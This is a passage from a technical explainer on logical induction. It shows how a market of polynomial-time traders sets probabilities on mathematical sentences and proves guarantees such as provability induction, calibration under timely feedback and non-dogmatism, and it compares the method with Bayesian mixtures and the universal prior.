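| 16–17 | Proved | Buys 0.2 | Sells 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 18 | Proved | Buys 0.1 | Sells 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 19 onward | Proved | No trade | Out of the market | 0.90 |

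In this example, the proof has no immediate effect on the price. The market maker uses only the firm's orders to set the price and does not use the deductive process. Theorems affect those orders through the traders' budgets and through any strategies that depend on theorems, but neither trader here has such a strategy.

On each of the first eight days, trader 2 sells 0.4 shares for 28 cents. Those shares turn out to be worth 40 cents, so it loses 12 cents on each sale. After day 17 it is 96 cents behind and can lose only 4 cents more. On day 18 the budgeting step reduces its order, and the price rises to 80 cents. At that price, selling 0.2 shares loses exactly 4 cents. Trader 2 then drops out, leaving trader 1 to set the price. Trader 1 was 84 cents behind after day 15 in worlds where φ is false, but the release of φ removes those worlds.

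With only these two traders, the price stays at 90 cents even though φ is a theorem. The full firm also contains a trader that buys one share of φ every day from day 16. It can't lose money in any plausible world, so no budget restricts it. Its orders push the price up, and anyone who keeps selling φ for less than $1 eventually runs out of money.

### How a stake differs from a prior weight

The price of 0.70 is the average of 0.9 and 0.3 with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. A Bayesian mixture with those weights would give the same forecast. Trader 2 also loses its influence after bad predictions, much as a hypothesis loses posterior weight.

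However, the firm's weights of 1/4 and 1/8 never change. Unlike a Kelly bettor, who stakes everything each time, a trader bets whatever its formulas specify, up to a limit set by its budget. Profits raise that limit, but the trader gains influence only if its formulas call for larger orders. Trader 1, for example, makes money on φ but never increases its orders. A trader can also stay out of most of the market, as a specialist does.

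Kosoy cautioned in cousin_it's thread that the starting weights are not a true prior. Unlike the hypotheses in a mixture, traders need not be rivals. Suppose one trader is good at recognising large primes and another at predicting the outputs of a certain slow program. Both can be right, and accurate prices need both, though neither covers most of arithmetic. A trader's weight is therefore only its share in the firm, and whoever writes the algorithm chooses the trader's place on the list.

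Kosoy also pointed out that there may be several fixed points. If the firm buys φ only below 40 cents and sells it only above 60 cents, every price from 40 to 60 cents is a fixed point. The algorithm uses whichever acceptable price its search reaches first, so two logical inductors with the same traders and weights can assign different probabilities.

A trader's starting weight still limits how often the market can repeat a mistake, but much less tightly than in a specialist ensemble. For a perfect specialist with weight 1/1024, the limit on forecasts of 0.9 or less was 65. Suppose the tenth trader buys theorems priced below 90 cents, one share at a time, and waits for the deductive process to release each one before buying another. It gains at least 10 cents per purchase and its net loss never reaches $1, so the $6,144 limit on its gains allows up to 61,440 purchases. The 61,440 doesn't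 include mispriced theorems the trader passes over while waiting for a proof.

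## What has been proved about logical inductors, and what has not

By definition, no polynomial-time trader can exploit a logical inductor. The other guarantees follow because, if the prices kept missing a pattern, some polynomial-time trader would profit from it without limit, which the definition rules out. This argument is shortest for the pattern "every even bit is 1".

### A trader that bets only on even bits

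Garrabrant and colleagues note that the method works for any claims that are true or false, as long as some process settles them over time. The claims could be about the bits of a webcam image instead of mathematics. Let the market's forecast be the price of "bit n is 1" on day n, and suppose the bit arrives before day n + 1. In the formal definition, a program supplies the settled claims, and no program can supply uncomputable odd-numbered bits. But on any day the algorithm uses only the claims settled so far, so it can also run on bits from an outside source.

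Suppose the partial hypothesis E, that every even bit is 1, is true, and treat E as a trader. On each even day n, E buys one share of "bit n is 1" if the price is 90 cents or less, and nothing if it is 95 cents or more. At prices in between, it buys a proportionate fraction of a share. Until the bit arrives, E could lose at most 90 cents. When it arrives, the share is worth $1, so E has gained at least 10 cents on any share that cost 90 cents or less.

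If the price were 90 cents or less on infinitely many even days, E's gains would have no upper limit, and E would exploit the market. But E's rule takes almost no computation, and no trader that easy to compute can exploit a logical inductor. The price can therefore be that low on only finitely many even days. The same argument works for 99 cents and every other price below $1, so the forecasts on the even bits converge to 1. The proof doesn't use the odd bits, so it holds even if they are uncomputable or an adversary chooses them after seeing the prices.

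The mixture of the even rule and the odd rule fails this test. On the all-zero sequence, it prices a 0 at 67 cents on every even bit, so a trader who buys one share each time gains 33 cents on every even bit, forever. The mixture's probability that all even bits are 0 alternates between 1/2 and 1/3, so another trader can keep buying shares in that claim at 33 cents and selling them at 50.

In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. But the trader must never own more than one share. Otherwise it might accumulate 10 shares before one sale, 100 before the next and 1,000 before the one after that, and its possible losses would have no limit.

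The argument also limits how many forecasts can be 0.9 or less. In the previous section's market, the limit was 61,440 if the tenth trader on the list bought one share at a time. The limit is much lower if the trader reinvests, starting with $1 and buying one share for every dollar it has. Each forecast of 0.9 or less then multiplies its money by at least 1.1, so the $6,144 limit on its gains allows at most 91 such forecasts. A perfect specialist with weight 1/1024 had a similar limit of 65.

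The comparison is less favourable further down the list. The trader in place k has a weight proportional to 2⁻ᵏ, so the limit grows in proportion to k and is about seven billion bad forecasts for the billionth trader. A list in order of length puts over a billion shorter programs before any 30-bit program. For a specialist with weight 2⁻³⁰, the limit is 197 bad forecasts.

### Why false forecasts become unaffordable

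Adding traders makes the criterion stricter, because the market must then avoid exploitation by the new traders as well as by E. In the algorithm, E's guarantee holds however the new traders choose their orders, as long as those orders vary continuously with prices and the traders' weighted budgets have a finite sum. An uncomputable trader would make the prices uncomputable too, but they would still converge to 1 on the even bits. This is the reasoning behind Garrabrant's remark in cousin_it's thread that uncomputable hypotheses don't harm logical induction's predictions on sub-patterns.

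Hypothesis G, which predicted every odd bit correctly but periodically made a false forecast about an even one, caused a Bayesian mixture to fail. Suppose G is instead one of three traders in a market, each with equal weight and a budget of $1, and the market maker finds the exact fixed point each day. On the odd bits, G orders 1 − p shares in the true value at price p, and trader C, who treats the odd bits as coin flips, orders 0.5 − p. These orders cancel at a price of 0.75, and C loses 6.25 cents per bit to G. After 16 odd bits, C has no money left. G alone then sets the price of the odd bits, correctly, and earns nothing more from them.

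On the even bits, E orders 1 − p shares in a 1. When G makes a false forecast, it orders 0.1 − p shares, which brings the price down to $0.55. G sells 0.45 shares at that price and loses about 20 cents. Its budget and its winnings from C come to $2, which pays for nine such forecasts and a smaller tenth, for which the price is $0.58. G can then no longer trade, and every later even bit has a price of $1. Spreading the false forecasts out doesn't help G, since it can afford at most ten.

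In the mixture, each odd bit halved the weight of every hypothesis that treated it as a coin flip, including those that were right about the even bits. In the market, G can win only what others stake on the odd bits, and E stakes nothing there. Some other trader could, for a while, win money from G on the even bits and lose it back on the odd ones. But E takes part of G's loss whenever a false forecast lowers the price enough for E to buy. E's total winnings are bounded, so this cycle must end.

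### Theorems whose proofs arrive late

In sequence prediction, each bit is revealed a day after it is forecast, but a theorem's proof may take much longer to arrive. *Provability induction* is the result that, for any sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, … in which a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n, the price of φₙ on day n converges to 1, no matter how long the proofs are.

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this in general. For each n, the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, because running the program proves it. For large enough n, the market gives this sentence a probability near 1 by day n, even though the run may take far more than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

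The trader in the proof resembles E, but it holds at most one unsettled share at a time. If it bought a share every day while the proofs fell further behind, its possible losses would grow without limit. It also needs a fast way to check whether a share has paid off, so it spends only about n² steps checking on day n. It may therefore detect a proof late, but it always detects it eventually.

The choice to check sentence n on day n is arbitrary. Taking every second sentence of the sequence gives another efficiently computable sequence, as does taking the sentence in position 10n³ + 3 for each n, so the price on day n of the nth sentence in each of these also approaches 1 as n grows. A companion theorem ensures that the price stays near 1 on all later days.

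Prices also come to reflect relations between sentences before they show which of the sentences are true. For the slow program, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" approach a sum of $1. If they were 50, 40 and 30 cents, a trader could sell one share of each for $1.20 and would later owe exactly $1. The theorem extends to any linear relation that a polynomial-time program can list. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices approach a sum of $3.

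If the axioms prove that the two sentences in each listed pair are equivalent, the prices of those two sentences approach each other. Vanessa Kosoy found this property missing from the results on the universal prior.

### Sequences that look random

Garrabrant and colleagues let sentence n be the claim that the digit of π in position Ack(n, n) is a 7. The Ackermann function, Ack, grows so fast that nobody could compute this digit by day n. Provability induction doesn't apply, because some of the sentences are false and no known fast program identifies the true ones. The market should give each sentence a probability of about 10%.

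The theorem requires the sequence to look random to the traders. Let w₁, w₂, … be weights between 0 and 1 with an infinite sum, which a polynomial-time program may calculate from the prices with the formulas available to traders. Such weights select a subsequence, possibly a fuzzy one. Let tᵢ be 1 if sentence i is true and 0 if it is false. The sequence is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if

(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ) → p

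for every such choice of weights. The price of sentence n on day n then converges to p. If it kept falling to 8 cents when p is 10%, a trader could buy at those times. About one share in ten would pay $1, for an average profit of 2 cents a share. Whether these digits of π really are pseudorandom in this sense is an assumption that nobody has proved.

Independent tosses of a biased coin are pseudorandom with probability one. So if each even bit is a 1 with probability 0.7, and the odd bits carry no information about later even bits, the argument implies that forecasts on the even bits converge to 0.7. The formal theorems do not cover this case directly, because they assume a program supplies the settled claims. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market can take in one random bit a day, but they do not give the details.

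### Calibration, and the problem of delay

If a sequence doesn't look random, the market's errors should at least average out. Write pᵢ for the price of sentence i on day i. *Recurring unbiasedness* says that, for any weights of the same kind and any efficiently computable sequence of sentences that the axioms settle, the average error

(w₁(p₁ − t₁) + … + wₙ(pₙ − tₙ))/(w₁ + … + wₙ)

comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. If the average converges, it converges to zero. With weights that select forecasts near 80%, about 80% of the selected sentences turn out to be true, provided the proportion settles down at all.

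A logical inductor's average error may not converge to zero, even if every forecast is reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues arrange sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true if a particular late digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. Without a way to predict these digits, the right price for every sentence is 50 cents. But after a true cluster, at least 90% of all the sentences so far are true, and after a false one, at most 10% are. The average error therefore keeps swinging between about −0.4 and 0.4.

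Traders can't correct such swings. Trading one share of each sentence in a cluster of a billion would risk $500 million on what amounts to a single coin toss, and the next cluster would require ten times as much. A trader with bounded losses has to stake about the same total on each cluster, however many sentences it contains.

Delay causes the same difficulty. Suppose sentence n remains unsettled until day 2ⁿ, and a trader may hold only one unsettled share at a time. A trader that starts on day 1 can buy on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and then not again until day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Provability induction still holds, since infinitely many profitable purchases are enough to exploit a market, however far apart they are. The same argument does not extend to an average over all the days, because nearly all of them fall between purchases.

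The average error is guaranteed to converge to zero only if the market gets timely feedback. The theorem covers any subsequence on which a polynomial-time program can determine how each sentence turned out before the market must price the next. Even bits that arrive within a day meet this condition, but the slow program's outputs generally do not. The results on provability induction, relations between sentences and recurring unbiasedness do not require timely feedback.

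A stronger version of the pseudorandomness theorem handles delay by testing frequencies only on widely spaced subsequences and limiting the total weight that falls between a sentence and its answer. It applies to the clusters and gives the correct price of 50 cents. To justify this definition, Garrabrant and colleagues refer to a 2016 paper on long delays by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor.

### Sentences that nothing settles

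If a sentence can be neither proved nor disproved, its price converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1 (the *non-dogmatism* theorem). If the price went to 0, a trader could buy one share when it fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would spend less than $1 in total on an unlimited number of shares. Since no theorem ever rules out the worlds where the sentence is true, the trader's possible gains would be unlimited.

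This doesn't guarantee that a logical inductor obeys Cromwell's rule on any particular day. Its prices can rise again after reaching zero, unlike Bayesian posterior weights. For example, resetting every price to zero on day 23 and leaving the other days unchanged still gives a logical inductor.

Non-dogmatism keeps the price of an unprovable generalisation below 1 in the limit, even if the prices of its successive instances approach 1. Assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. For each n, "no proof of a contradiction has Ack(n, n) or fewer symbols" is then a theorem, so by provability induction its price on day n goes to 1. But Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the price of "there is no proof of a contradiction" stays below 1 in the limit. Similarly, if "every even bit is 1" is a single sentence about all positions, no finite number of observed bits proves it, and its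 price stays below 1 while the forecast for the next even bit approaches 1.

Haim Gaifman wanted belief in a true generalisation to approach certainty as a reasoner sees all its instances. Sawin and Demski proved that no computer can approximate beliefs that have this property, are non-dogmatic and satisfy even a weak form of consistency.

The final prices also contain a predictor for ordinary data. Add symbols b₁, b₂, … that the axioms don't mention, and let P(x) be the limiting price of the claim that these symbols spell out the string x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

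P(x) ≥ C × M(x) for every string x,

where M is the universal prior and C is a positive constant. P therefore dominates M, and M doesn't dominate P. A logical inductor gives positive probability to the set of all complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, meaning those that settle every sentence. M gives this set probability zero, because otherwise a program could produce such an extension by chance, which is impossible.

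cousin_it proposed, and later retracted, conditioning the universal prior M on one proved sentence after another. The problem is that the probability M gives to all the axioms of arithmetic together shrinks to zero. Arithmetic is therefore a world with prior probability zero, and M's forecasts may go wrong.

Dominance applies only to the limiting prices, which no program can compute. These prices would also be vulnerable to the earlier counterexamples. Someone could take P as a fixed prior and update it by Bayes' rule on an uncomputable sequence to which it gives probability zero. If G then joined the mixture, it could spoil the forecasts again, because only trading as bits arrive protects the forecasts of the even bits.

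### How long it takes, and what it costs

The theorems describe what happens eventually. A logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days, so the criterion allows any prices for the first billion days.

No program can compute how long a user must wait, either. Suppose one could calculate, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking its price against these deadlines. If the sentence were a theorem, the search would eventually find a proof. If it were not, non-dogmatism would keep its limiting price below $1, so for some margin the price would eventually be too low after the deadline. The procedure would therefore decide which sentences are provable, which no program can do. This result holds for every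 logical inductor. It is compatible with the limit of 91 bad forecasts, because that limit does not restrict when they occur.

Running time is just as serious a problem. For only 20 sentences, the market maker checks about a million assignments of true and false for each list of prices it tries. With prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible lists, and the required precision doubles every day. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't meant for practical use and compare it to Solomonoff's theory rather than to working software. Allowing only a smaller class of traders, such as those that run in at most a multiple of n² steps, would make the market faster to compute but less capable. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence.

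A logical inductor also cannot choose which questions to spend computation on. Someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture can't direct the computation toward it, because the algorithm works through its list of traders regardless. There is a further problem when a deterministic agent uses a logical inductor to choose between actions. To compare three actions, the agent has to consider what would happen if it took each one, although it will take only one. For the other two, it has to assume a false statement about its own program. Once the deductive process refutes such a statement, the statement's price goes to zero, and no theorem guarantees that probabilities conditional on it are reasonable.

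### Extending Bayes or replacing it

In the limit, a logical inductor's prices form a single probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. The conditional probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 100%. The cap is needed because early prices can be inconsistent. For example, if "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, the ratio is 1,200%. With the cap, the prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor for the axioms with ψ added. One can also start with no mathematical axioms and condition on those of Peano arithmetic one at a time.

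From day to day, however, the market doesn't update by Bayes' rule. A Bayesian who learns φ immediately raises its probability to 1, but in the example with two traders, the release of φ had no immediate effect on φ's price. Prices can also change without a new theorem, because the traders have had more time to calculate. Bayes' rule can't produce such a change, because it assumes that the reasoner has already worked out what every hypothesis implies.

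Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that logical inductors could already replace perfect Bayesians in theoretical models of reasoners, for instance in economics and game theory. This is attractive partly because a trader can be useful while knowing very little. If φ and "not φ" cost 40 cents each, a trader can buy both and gain 20 cents without knowing what φ means. Scientific theories are similarly limited in scope. A law of planetary motion makes no predictions about heredity, but it can contribute to the same body of knowledge as a theory that does.

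That comparison doesn't make a trader's money a measure of how close its theory is to the truth. The trader that bought φ and "not φ" has no theory of φ, and a trader that agrees with the market price earns nothing, even when the price is right. Two copies of a successful trader would have to share the available profit, though each would be as accurate as the original. The algorithm doesn't need such a measure, because the traders' weights in the firm are fixed.

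cousin_it's view that any good method should be approximately Bayesian fares better against the theorems than one might expect. Learning a sub-pattern doesn't require a break with Bayes, as the specialist algorithm and Kusum's predictor both show. The predictor's error bound is also much more informative than what logical induction offers, but no program can compute its forecasts. Logical induction's prices are computable, and they respect logical relations between sentences that nobody has settled yet, which the specialist algorithm's guarantees do not cover.

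Neither approach fully settles how old evidence should count. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, and they treated it as strong support for the new theory. A Bayesian mixture would have scored the theory on those observations from the start, as if someone had already thought of it. In the logical induction algorithm, by contrast, a trader earns nothing for explaining facts that were already known when it joined the market. The forward-looking version of open-minded Bayesianism has the same drawback.
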